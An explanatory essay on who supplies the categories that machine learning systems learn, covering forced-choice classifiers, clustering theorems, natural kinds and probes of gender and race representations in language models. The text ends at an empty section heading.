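# Who supplies the categories that machine learning systems learn, and how designers' norms become embedded

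## What does it mean to supply a category to a learning system?

Classification, in machine learning, is the task of sorting cases into categories. An email program sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam"; a face-analysis program may sort photographs into "woman" and "man". Engineers give a computer many examples with an answer attached to each, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers and also works on new cases. The rule comes from the data, but somebody has usually drawn up the list of possible answers before training begins, and the trained program can only choose from that list.

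The word "classification" also has an older, wider sense. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine learning datasets, uses it for the ways communities sort people and things and come to see their own categories as natural, and uses classification "tasks" for the technical operation. Both senses apply whenever the cases are people. "Woman", "under 18" and "South Asian" were used in law, on forms and in conversation long before engineers put them into programs. Many such categories are social kinds, meaning that their existence or boundaries depend on what people believe and do.

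### From a list to a decision

Take a shop that has a camera over the door and wants to know what share of its visitors are women. It decides to use supervised learning, that is, learning from labelled examples. (Unsupervised learning finds patterns in data that carry no labels, and zero-shot classification lets a user type in the categories at the moment of use.)

The shop first needs a target, the measurable quantity the system will predict. A camera records faces and clothes, so the target will be a stand-in for what the shop cares about, most likely the gender an onlooker would guess from the picture. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a statement to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes the same step in hiring. Employers ask for software that finds "good" candidates, and someone has to turn "good" into a specific property of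 an employee's record before learning can start. Reasonable people would pick different properties, and each choice may disadvantage some groups more than others.

The next step is to define the label set, the complete list of categories the classifier may choose from (here "woman" and "man"). Annotators, who are people or now often other models, attach one of these labels to each photograph in a collection. Engineers treat the labels as ground truth, the correct answers for training and testing, whatever their origin. Engineers also decide which features of each case the computer receives. As Ciston points out, an infrared camera captures the heat of a face but not the colour of its eyes, so the choice of equipment partly determines what a system can learn.

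Training is a long series of small corrections. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, and it produces one score per category for each photograph. The training program turns the scores into probabilities, looks up the label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled category. If the label is "woman" and the model gave "woman" 47.5%, the penalty is 0.74. The program then shifts the adjustable values slightly to reduce the penalty, which has fallen to 0.11 by the time the model gives "woman" 90% for this photograph.

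The penalty depends only on the model's output and the label. If the annotators had labelled every short-haired person "man", a model that did the same would have a penalty near zero. It would also do almost perfectly on test photographs that the same annotators had labelled, because accuracy on such a test is agreement with the annotators. As Barocas and Selbst wrote, the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth".

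Labels do not completely determine the rule a model learns, though. If every woman in the photographs has long hair, a rule about hair and a rule about jaws may fit the labels equally well. Which rule the model learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it prefer one pattern over others that fit the data equally well. Engineers generally choose the method without considering gender.

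The last thing to set is the threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as belonging to a category. The shop might count a visitor as a woman whenever the probability passes 50%, or it might ignore any face for which neither category reaches 90%.

### The forced choice

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with a function named softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For K categories with scores o₁ to o_K, the probability of category j is

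p(j) = exp(o_j) / (exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K))

Suppose a face in poor light gets a score of 0.1 for "man" and 0 for "woman". Since exp(0.1) is about 1.105 and exp(0) is 1, the probability of "man" is 1.105/2.105, or 52.5%, and that of "woman" is 47.5%. With a threshold of 50%, the output is "man", although the image provides almost no evidence for that answer over the other.

The percentages depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 10.1 and 10 give the same percentages as scores of 0.1 and 0. If the scores are read as amounts of evidence, a face with a lot of evidence for both categories and a face with none for either come out alike. The percentages must add up to 100 whatever the picture shows, so with two categories one always gets at least half. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019), one of several papers that object to this, attributes it to a "closed world assumption"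 that every case belongs to one of the predefined classes.

A near tie is at least a visible sign of a problem. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) deals with a worse case, in which an input unlike the training data still gets a high probability for a known class. A mannequin in the shop's doorway might score 4 for "woman" and 0 for "man", which softmax would convert to a 98.2% probability for "woman".

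The system cannot answer "neither" unless a designer adds that category. *Source code for malaya_speech.gender*, from the open-source voice classifier malaya-speech, includes a similar one, setting the labels to "female", "male" and "not a gender". Suppose the shop adds "neither" as a third category and the dim face scores 2 for it. "Neither" then gets about 78%, "man" 12% and "woman" 11%. The new category also needs training examples that carry its label. Without them, "neither" would never be the correct answer during training, and the corrections would push its score down. Someone must also decide what the category includes. A mannequin and a non-binary person, whose gender is neither male nor female, would both qualify, but for different reasons.

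A classifier needs a separate mechanism to answer "cannot tell". *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) presents a reject option, which withholds an answer when the highest probability is too low. The method uses examples held back from training to set a separate threshold for each category, and looks for regions where the rejected answers are more often wrong than right. It would probably reject the answer for the dim face at 52.5%, but would not reliably reject the one for the mannequin at 98.2%, because high-probability answers pass the threshold.

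ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank in Washington, thought that critics of two-answer tools give too little weight to a remedy customers already have. Most of these tools return a confidence level with each prediction, such as 90% for "Male". The objection is fair for the dim face, because a customer who sees 52.5% can disregard the answer. But it doesn't help a person whom neither answer fits, because the confidence level concerns only the listed answers. AWS's *FaceDetail*, a reference page for Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, also lists a separate confidence that the picture contains a face rather than another object, such as a tree. Customers can use this value to screen out pictures of trees, but the non-binary visitor's face is detectable and still gets one of the two labels.

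### Where a category comes from, who belongs to it, and what it is for

Disputes about such systems often treat three questions as one: where the category comes from, who belongs to it, and what someone does with the result. Rekognition is a useful example because its documentation separates them.

The service predicts one of two values from a face, male or female. When a customer looks up a celebrity by an identifier, however, AWS lists four possible values for the person's known gender identity: Male, Female, Nonbinary and Unlisted. Nothing about faces or celebrities required Amazon to use these lists, and the company evidently had a longer list available than the one it uses for faces.

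The rule for membership differs in each case. For faces, AWS states that the gender prediction is based on physical appearance in one image and that customers should not use it to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor wearing a long-haired wig and earrings for a role, whom the system might predict to be female. That prediction may be correct if the rule is how a person looks in the picture, but it is false as a statement about the actor.

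AWS recommends using the gender predictions for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users, where nobody needs to identify individuals. This is sensible because, in a count, misclassifying a woman as a man may offset misclassifying a man as a woman, at least if the two errors are about equally common. If a shop used the same predictions to decide who may enter a changing room, a misclassified person could be turned away, and errors about other people would not make up for that.

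For age, AWS says the service instead returns an estimated range, so customers have to create any categories themselves. If the range for a face is 16 to 22, a customer who needs to know whether the person is "under 18" has to decide whether to count them as such.

Each of the three questions has to be answered separately. Someone may accept "woman" and "man" as the list of categories and still deny that a face shows which one a person belongs to. Someone else may accept guessing from appearance for a visitor count but object strongly to it at a changing-room door.

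### How a norm gets in without anyone intending it

A norm is a standard of what is normal, correct or acceptable, whether stated or taken for granted. Even if the shop's staff believe neither, at least two norms are built into its classifier: that everyone is either a woman or a man, and that one can tell which by looking.

The most widely used account of how this happens, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), predates current methods. It distinguishes three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when a system is used. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places this work at the point in the late 1990s when algorithmic bias became a distinct academic field.

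In the shop, the two-item list is preexisting bias if the engineers copied it from a customer registration form. The forced choice at 52.5% is technical bias. Emergent bias would appear if the shop later used its visitor counter at the changing rooms, which nobody had designed it for. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies the scheme to machine learning and highlights systems that keep learning from people's responses, such as clicks and likes, so that an initial bias can grow with use. The paper also observes that preexisting bias can be studied reasonably well with statistics, which may explain some of the attention it gets. But if the data contain only "woman" and "man", comparing error rates between the two cannot reveal that a third answer is missing.

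The borders between the three kinds are not sharp. For example, softmax works just as well with three categories as with two, so the limit of two becomes a technical constraint only after someone has chosen that number.

Hiring offers a case in which nobody chooses the norm at all. If managers have consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, then, Barocas and Selbst explained, a model that trains on those decisions may learn to do likewise. They called the resulting discrimination "almost always an emergent property" of the process and not a conscious choice by programmers. (Their "emergent" means that the result comes out of the procedure. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms the managers' prejudice is preexisting bias.)

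Bowker and Star (1999) argued in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine, nursing and apartheid South Africa, that categories become invisible once they work. This would explain why people so rarely notice the norms in a list. Bowker and Star defined a classification system as "a set of boxes (metaphorical or literal)" into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally, such a system applies consistent principles, its categories exclude one another, and it covers everything in its domain. The two had found no working system that meets these requirements and doubted that any could.

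Softmax assigns probabilities that sum to one across the listed categories, so it treats them as mutually exclusive and complete, as that ideal requires, whether or not they are so in the world. It cannot make the principle behind the list consistent. The shop's classifier also has no equivalent of leaving a box empty or writing in the margin, as a clerk can when a form does not fit.

Older classification systems made explicit room for cases that fit no category. In the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to count causes of death, the phrase "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout the lower levels but never at the top. According to Bowker and Star, this keeps the uncertainty from concentrating in any single disease. The same history shows how a revision can remove a category. English records for 1650 attribute deaths to wolves. By 1948 the international list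 divided deaths from animals into venomous and non-venomous and gave only dogs and rats their own categories, so a death by wolf could no longer be recorded as one.

Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They regarded this as inescapable and "not bad, but dangerous". Their cases show both the danger and the possible benefits. Under apartheid, the South African state divided people into four racial groups and tied residence, work and education to the result. More than 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and officials rejected most of the appeals. American nursing researchers drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions so that hospitals would record work that had previously been hidden in the room charge. Leaving people or their work out of a classification is also a choice with disadvantages. The nurses knew this,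 but they also knew that a detailed list would make it easier for managers to watch them.

Designers also take categories from existing systems, along with the norms in them. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images that transformed computer vision, took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) report in *Large Datasets* that ImageNet's own team later found only 158 of its 2,832 categories of person fit to keep. Tencent ML-Images, also built on WordNet, still had "bad person" and "mamma's boy" among its image classes. Probably nobody decided that a computer should recognise such people by sight, and the classes were included because they were already in WordNet.

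### Who counts as a designer

If norms can enter at so many points, "designer" has to cover anyone who fixes a system's categories, labels, target or threshold, not only the engineer who trains the model. The researchers who adopted WordNet's nouns as image categories were designing an image classifier, unlike the people who compiled WordNet. The shop manager who commissioned the visitor count, and so picked the target, is also a designer.

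It is harder to say whether annotators supply categories. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelance and outsourced workers who collect and label images for computer vision. Clients often expect these workers to apply identity labels quickly and objectively, almost as a machine would. But the workers brought their own perspectives on identity to the job, and social biases entered the data where the clients' instructions did not account for this. Annotators are therefore partly designers, because they decide which label an image gets. However, they seldom choose the set of labels, and they cannot record a third answer if their screen offers only two.

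Customers also make design choices. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, a customer can send every prediction below a chosen confidence to human reviewers and change that threshold at any time to balance accuracy against cost. Two shops using the same model may therefore treat the dim face at 52.5% differently, with one recording a man and the other sending the image to a reviewer.

We can hold people responsible for the particular choices they made, so a definition this broad need not spread responsibility so widely that no one is accountable. The manager is responsible for deciding to ask about gender, the engineer is responsible for listing only two options, and whoever set the threshold is responsible for letting the system act on 52.5%.

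## Could an algorithm find social categories in data alone?

The shop manager might hope to avoid responsibility for the list of categories by not writing one. Staff could measure visitors without labelling anybody and have a program sort the visitors into groups. Even if the program returned two groups, and one held nearly all the women, that would not show that the data had contained the categories all along.

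Clustering is a kind of unsupervised learning that divides a collection of cases into groups whose members resemble one another. Before a program can cluster people, somebody has to decide what makes two people alike.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that logic alone cannot determine which things belong in the same category. His result, the ugly duckling theorem, implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

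Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo visit the shop. Someone with no prior opinion about which classes are sensible has to admit every class that can be formed from these three people. Each person is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes: the empty one, three with one member, three with two members, and one with everybody. We can measure the similarity of two people by the number of classes on which they agree, meaning that both belong or neither does. Ana and Ben agree on four: the empty class, {Cleo}, {Ana, Ben} and the class of all three. The other two pairs also agree on four.

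We can prove this for any number of people, n, by choosing two of them, x and y, and pairing each class that lacks x with the class formed by adding x to it. Within a pair, x's membership changes and y's does not, so x and y agree on exactly one of the two classes. The 2ⁿ classes form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, so x and y agree on 2ⁿ⁻¹ classes, exactly half. The proof relies only on x and y being different people.

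The same problem arises with real data, even though a camera records definite features. Suppose it records only long hair and glasses. Ana has both, Ben has long hair but no glasses, and Cleo has neither. Ana agrees with Ben on one feature and with Cleo on none, so she seems more similar to Ben. But other features can be built from these two, such as "exactly one of long hair and glasses". Hair and glasses give four combinations, and a yes-or-no feature can give either answer for each, so there are 16 possible features. By the same pairing argument, any two people with different combinations agree on exactly 8 of the 16. Ana therefore resembles Ben more than Cleo only if hair and glasses count for more than the features built from them.

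Two people can therefore be more alike than another two only if some classes or features carry more weight than others. That weighting is an inductive bias, and it must be in place before the clustering starts.

### Four visitors and a unit of measurement

Practical programs get their weighting from a measure of distance. The best-known method, k-means, treats each case as a point and represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its points. The user chooses k, the number of clusters. The program places k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the total squared error, the sum of the squared distances between the points and their centres.

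Suppose the shop records four visitors' hair length and their height above 1.5 metres, both in units of 10 cm. The visitors are at (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3). The first has a shaved head and is 1.5 metres tall, and the last has 40 cm of hair and is 1.8 metres tall.

With two clusters, one option is to split left from right, which separates the visitors with shaved heads from those with long hair. The centres are (0, 1.5) and (4, 1.5), every visitor is 1.5 units from a centre, and the total squared error is 4 × 1.5² = 9. The other obvious option is to split top from bottom, which separates the tall from the short. Every visitor is then 2 units from a centre, and the error is 4 × 2² = 16. No division into two groups has a lower error than the split by hair.

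If the staff instead record height in units of 5 cm, the vertical numbers double, so the visitors are at (0,0), (0,6), (4,0) and (4,6). Splitting left from right now gives a total squared distance to the cluster centres of 4 × 3² = 36, while splitting top from bottom still gives 16. The best clusters are now the tall and the short, although the visitors' heights and hair lengths have not changed.

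Even with the units fixed, the result can depend on where the program puts its first centres. In the original units, if the centres start at (0,0) and (0,3), the program groups the two short visitors together and the two tall visitors together. The centres then move to (2,0) and (2,3) and stay there, although the other split has a smaller error. Users normally run the program from many starting points and keep the result with the smallest error, but this does not help them choose the units.

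The usual remedy for differences in units is standardization, which rescales every variable to a common spread. If hair length and height both run from 0 to 1, each of the two splits has an error of 1, so neither fits the data better. Standardization is also a decision about how much each variable should count. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, gives the example of a questionnaire with a ten-point scale. If almost everyone answers one item with a number between 4 and 7, people may have found it uninteresting, and stretching those answers would give the item too much influence.

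A case from research on social classes shows how such a decision can create a category. Hennig and a colleague wanted to cluster people by savings, among other things. They used logarithms because the difference between $20,000 and $40,000 matters about as much socially as the difference between $2 million and $4 million. Some people have no savings, and zero has no logarithm, so they first had to add a constant to everyone's savings. If the constant is $1, the distance between someone with nothing and someone with $100 is 4.6 on the new scale, almost three times the distance between $100 and $500. Many clustering methods will then put people without savings in a cluster of their own, whatever their education or occupation. If the constant is $50, the first distance is 1.1 and the second is 1.3, and the cluster need not appear. The researchers chose $50 because they considered having no savings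 socially similar to having a few hundred dollars. That seems right, but it's a judgement about society, and they made it before the algorithm ran.

### How many groups?

The squared error cannot determine the number of clusters, because it keeps falling as clusters are added. In the original units, the error is 25 for one cluster, 9 for two, 4.5 for three and 0 when each visitor has a separate cluster.

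One popular rule, the elbow method, picks the number of clusters at which the error falls by the largest factor. As *Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) defines it, the rule excludes both a single cluster and as many clusters as points. For the four visitors, the error falls by a factor of 25/9, about 2.8, at two clusters and 9/4.5, or 2, at three, so the rule recommends two. Because of the exclusions, it could never have found that the visitors form no groups. The shop's two-category classifier had the same defect, since it could not answer "neither" for any input.

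A clustering algorithm can give nearly the same result each time it is run on new data, even when the data contain no real groups. Hennig describes points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. The points form no groups, yet k-means with two clusters will cut the rectangle across the middle almost every time. Other methods estimate the number of clusters by assuming that each one has a particular statistical shape, such as a bell curve. If the real shapes differ even slightly from the assumed ones, the number estimated by a standard criterion will keep rising as the data grow, because extra clusters improve the fit. Hennig concludes that the useful number of clusters "cannot be decided by the data alone without user input".

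### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what any clustering method should do, whatever its formula. He considered functions that take the distances between all pairs of points and return a partition, which divides the points into clusters that do not overlap.

He proposed three axioms. Scale invariance means that multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition. Richness means that every partition is the output for some set of distances. Consistency means that the partition stays the same if no two points in the same cluster move further apart and no two points in different clusters move closer together.

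No function satisfies all three axioms, though each seems harmless on its own. Suppose one did. By richness, it puts every point in a separate cluster for some distances, d₁, and puts all the points together for others, d₂. If we multiply d₁ by a small enough number, every distance falls below the corresponding one in d₂, and by scale invariance the points remain separate. If we then increase the distances until they equal d₂, we are only increasing distances between clusters, because every point is its own cluster. By consistency, the points must still be separate, which contradicts the function putting them together for d₂.

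A method can satisfy any two of the axioms. Single linkage, for example, starts with each point in its own cluster and keeps joining the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. It violates richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance. The user has to supply that number, distance or fraction.

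Many people took the theorem to mean that nobody can coherently define clustering. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, replied that the contradiction comes largely from Kleinberg's formalism, and they objected to his consistency axiom in particular. Six clusters can move apart so that they form three well-separated groups. Dividing the data into three is then the better choice, even though the six clusters are no worse than before, but Kleinberg's axiom requires the function to keep returning the six.

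They therefore applied the axioms to measures that grade a proposed partition. Consistency then requires only that the drift not worsen the original partition's grade, so another partition may overtake it. To prove that the new axioms are compatible, they showed that a measure called the relative margin satisfies them. One takes a representative point from each cluster, divides every other point's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages these ratios. The grade is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and lower grades are better.

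This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but the ranking of the splits still depends on the units. For the four visitors in the original units, the relative margin is 0.60 for the split by hair and 0.75 for the split by height. With height in units of 5 cm, the margins are 0.67 and 0.55, so the ranking reverses. Scale invariance doesn't prevent this because it covers only changes that multiply all distances by the same number, and changing the unit of one variable rescales the data in only one direction. Ackerman and Ben-David also showed that several different measures satisfy their axioms, so a user still has to choose among them.

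Cohen-Addad and colleagues weakened the consistency axiom in another way. When points move closer together within clusters and farther apart between them, the partition has to stay the same only if the best number of clusters, according to the elbow method, has not changed. Single linkage always satisfies the revised axioms. They proved that k-means does too when the clusters are of roughly similar size and every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own. They cite a thesis popular among researchers in the field, that "clustering is difficult only when it does not matter", meaning that if the data have no clear groups, little depends on where the borders go. That may be true for holiday photographs, but when a system decides who may enter a changing room, the people near the border are the ones it is most likely to turn away by mistake.

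### Rotating the factors

Another branch of unsupervised learning looks for the separate factors that make cases differ. In portraits, these might include how old and how feminine a face looks. If a program could find such factors without labels, a designer might derive the categories from them. Researchers call a representation disentangled when a change in one underlying factor changes only one of the numbers that represent the case.

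In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that data alone cannot guarantee that an algorithm will recover the separate factors that produced the data. They assumed that a random process draws two or more independent hidden factors, written as numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d), and a second process turns them into a picture. The learner sees only the pictures. They proved that infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) exactly the same probability distribution as z, even though each number in f(z) depends on every number in z.

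A two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution makes this easy to see. Let z₁ be how old a face looks and z₂ how feminine it looks, both measured from the average, and suppose that they are independent with the same spread. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the distribution is a round hill that looks the same from every side. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

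u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², u and v have the same joint density as z₁ and z₂, and they are also independent of each other. But raising the apparent age, z₁, by 1 raises both u and v by about 0.71. A model built on u and v can rotate them back before drawing the face, so it produces the same portraits with the same frequencies. The portraits therefore give no reason to prefer "age" and "femininity" to "old and unfeminine" and "old and feminine". The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as an even spread over a square, but f must then be more complicated.

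Locatello and colleagues added that the task may still be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images of things such as simple shapes and cars. Settings and random starting values seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, so it doesn't settle what any particular trained model contains.

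Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), reports that imprecise labels on about 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on the same seven collections. For 100,000 images, that would be between 10 and 500 labelled examples. One reading is that the people who wrote those labels decided which factors the models would separate. But so few labels could hardly have been enough unless the images already had a structure for the labels to pick out.

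### The case for categories that are already there

A realist can adopt the second reading. By "realist" I mean here someone who holds that some divisions exist whether or not anyone draws them.

A realist can accept all of these theorems, because they show that learning needs some inductive bias, not that all biases are equally good. Under the ugly duckling theorem, any two things are equally similar if every class counts equally, but the realist holds that classes shouldn't count equally.

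One reason to prefer some categories over others is that they are more useful for prediction. A doctor who learns that a patient's snakebite was venomous can better predict what will happen next and which treatment will help. The class made up of this snake, the shop's umbrella stand and Ben supports no predictions, although the theorem counts it too. Researchers can test such differences on new cases, so data can show that one category is better than another once somebody has said what it should predict.

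Philosophers call classes thought to exist in nature independently of us "natural kinds", and the chemical elements are a standard candidate. According to *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* (Ward, 2023), a dominant line of thought takes natural kinds to be clusters of objects with shared properties. If so, a clustering algorithm seems the right tool for finding them. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, summarises a dispute about this between the philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg. Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. Sterkenburg objected that no general guarantee is possible, and Watson replied that he had meant only that something like clustering is an essential part of any effort to identify them.

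Watson's weaker claim is compatible with everything Kleinberg proved, but it leaves much of the work to people. The history of oxygen suggests what that work is. Joseph Priestley isolated the gas in 1774 but believed until he died that it was air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a new substance by 1777, though he too was wrong about some of its properties. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, argues that discovering a natural kind takes both an observation and an at least partly correct concept of what was observed. He found that the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024 fit this account. A clustering program might supply the observation, as Priestley did, by showing that some cases stand apart from the rest, but somebody would still have to work out what those cases have in common and whether it matters.

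The strongest formal support for realism comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent must account for everything that links the two sets, so that once you know the latent, one set gives you no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

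Alice can be certain exactly when either set of observations alone is enough to work out her latent. For example, a thermometer gives the same reading in either of two distant parts of a container of gas, and once the temperature is known, the details of one part provide no information about the other. Bob's latent has to contain all the information that the two parts share, so it has to contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of temperature as such. The condition is also necessary, because Bob might use either set of observations as his latent, and Alice's must be a function of whichever he uses. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

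Suppose we apply the theorem to gender, using a photograph of a person's face as one observation and a recording of their voice as the other. "Woman or man" would meet the conditions if the face and the voice were each enough to settle the answer, and if nothing else connected them. Neither condition is fully met. Some people have a face that listeners would not expect from their voice, and old faces go with old voices among both women and men. A latent variable that also included age would come closer. Realists can therefore use the theorem as a precise test, which a social category may pass to some degree or fail.

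It has two limits as an argument for discovery from data alone. First, Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide up what they observe. Second, the guarantee concerns information, which need not determine the axes. In the portrait example, the factors z₁ and z₂ are functions of u and v, and vice versa, so someone who uses one pair can translate into the other, but this doesn't make either pair the correct one.

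### What a cluster has to do with the category

Hennig (2018), in *What are the true clusters?*, separates two aims that people often confuse. A researcher with a realist aim wants to discover meaningful structure that exists apart from the analysis, while one with a constructive aim wants to divide the data for a practical reason, whether or not the groups differ in any essential way. A shop that wants three sizes of shirt has a constructive aim. It needs three clusters of customers who could wear the same size, even though human bodies come in no natural number of sizes.

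He thinks even a researcher with a realist aim has to make decisions, because the researcher must say how the structure of interest relates to the available data. For example, he calls the division of people into male and female meaningful, but points out that women and men may not differ significantly in their answers to a given attitude survey, let alone form separate clusters. If an algorithm finds no such clusters in the survey, that doesn't show the categories are unreal. Even if it did find them, other divisions could also be real, since people can usually be divided into real categories in many ways.

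The same point applies to social class. Marx defined classes by ownership of the means of production, while others look at occupation, education, wealth or who has contact with whom. A researcher who picks the variables implicitly decides which kind of class the algorithm can find. Hennig, a constructivist, thinks that categories are human constructions, but he doesn't think that any categories will do. Some distinctions seem inescapable once we confront a reality we don't control, and he wants researchers to revise their categories when the data don't fit them.

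Social kinds add a difficulty that oxygen does not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, the norms and practices on which such kinds depend may change in response to the classification itself. Apartheid is an extreme case. A clustering program that received South Africans' addresses, schools and jobs from the 1970s might well have recovered something close to the four official racial groups. Those clusters would have been real and useful for prediction, but largely because officials had enforced the list. (Benthall and Haynes later proposed using unsupervised learning to look for segregation of this kind.)

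Predictive success may not be enough to settle which social categories a designer should use. Brigandt argues in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’* that philosophers should study any kind together with the human aims, including ethical ones, that lead people to refer to it. An investigator of housing discrimination and an official who wanted to enforce segregation could use the same four groups and predict equally well with them, but the case for using the groups would be very different.

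### Gender, age and ethnicity

The theorems imply that an algorithm without any bias could not discover "woman" and "man", but a reasonable choice of bodily measurements might still produce two overlapping clusters that largely match those words. Bodily traits do vary together, and no theorem implies that people invented this pattern. But the clusters would describe only the measured traits. The shop would still have to decide whether to classify visitors by body, by appearance or by their own account, and how to classify a visitor who fell between the clusters.

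Age is different, because the time since a person's birth exists whatever anyone calls it. But clustering cannot supply the legal meaning of a border. If a population were spread evenly between 0 and 90 years, k-means with two clusters would put the border at 45, and with three it would put them at 30 and 60. With five clusters, the lowest border would fall at 18. That would match the category "under 18" only because 90 divided by 5 is 18, not because the calculation used any information about adulthood.

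Grouping people by ethnicity requires choosing both the variables and the number of groups. A program could cluster people by ancestry, language, religion or appearance, and the results might not agree. Using ancestry alone, it might find groups at the level of a village, a region or a continent, just as biologists, in Hennig's example, can find clusters at the level of subspecies, species or family. "South Asian" could correspond to a cluster at one of these levels and be informative for some purposes, and the theorems don't show that such a group is imaginary. But whoever uses it has to explain why that level and those variables are right for the decision at hand.

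## Do trained models contain gender and race categories that nobody gave them?

A trained model might still contain social categories, though nothing guarantees it. If any learning system has discovered them, it is probably a language model. Developers do not normally give language models a list of genders or races, yet the models' internal activity varies in regular ways with the gender and race of the people in a text.

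A language model does have labels of a sort, however. It is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the correct answer is the token the writer used. The vocabulary therefore serves as the label set, and the penalty is the same negative logarithm as for the shop's classifier. Suppose a novelist wrote "the nurse put down her bag". No annotator labelled the nurse a woman, but the novelist chose "her" over "his", and the model's penalty is smaller if it gave "her" a higher probability.

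### Probes

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. Most probes are linear. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

p(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a text's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability.

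In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 artificial messages in which a user states a gender, a race and a social class. They ran the messages through four models, one French, one Chinese and two American, and trained a separate probe for each attribute at each layer. They report results as AUC, which for gender is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score for "woman" than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes in the larger models and 0.92 in the smallest.

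These scores alone are weak evidence that the models contain such categories. One of the models represents each message by 2,880 numbers, and when there are more numbers than messages, a linear probe can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Accurate predictions on new messages would rule out this explanation, but the probe might still be detecting only the word "woman".

The better evidence comes from using the same probes on messages that state no gender or race. The gender probe for Magistral, the French model, reached 0.989 at predicting whether a first name is more common among women or men. The race probe reached 0.984 when given only a last name. When users mentioned their jobs, the probes' gender scores tracked the actual share of women in each occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Adding the gender direction to a model's activations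 also changed the first names it guessed for a user, so the model itself responds to that direction. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports similar directions for users' traits in several other chatbots.

This is good evidence of a pattern that nobody deliberately put there. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti supplied the categories and gave each attribute two values: male or female, Black or White, rich or poor. Like the shop's classifier, the probes had no category for a non-binary user.

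The effect of such choices is easier to see with more than two groups. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained race probes on a collection of statements about 13 groups. They formed four racial categories from these groups, putting "chinese" under Asian and "mexican" under Latino. For a second collection, of clinical notes, five categories were available, but two had almost no patients, so they used the other three: White, Black and Asian.

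They then translated each probe's direction into the words the model associates with it. When the notes implied race only through a patient's language or country of origin, the direction for "White" pointed to words such as "Russian", "Moscow" and "Polish", probably because American clinicians write down a patient's language when it is not English. The probe had learned which White patients' origins get into hospital notes, and the researchers labelled that pattern "White".

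The patterns are not always strong. *It's How You Ask*, a 2026 study of gendered writing styles, used probes on a small Llama model to classify the name at the end of a message as a woman's or a man's. The probes scored at most 0.717, where chance was about 0.5, but they classified the style of writing almost perfectly. Of the two, only the style affected the model's answers.

### Sparse autoencoders

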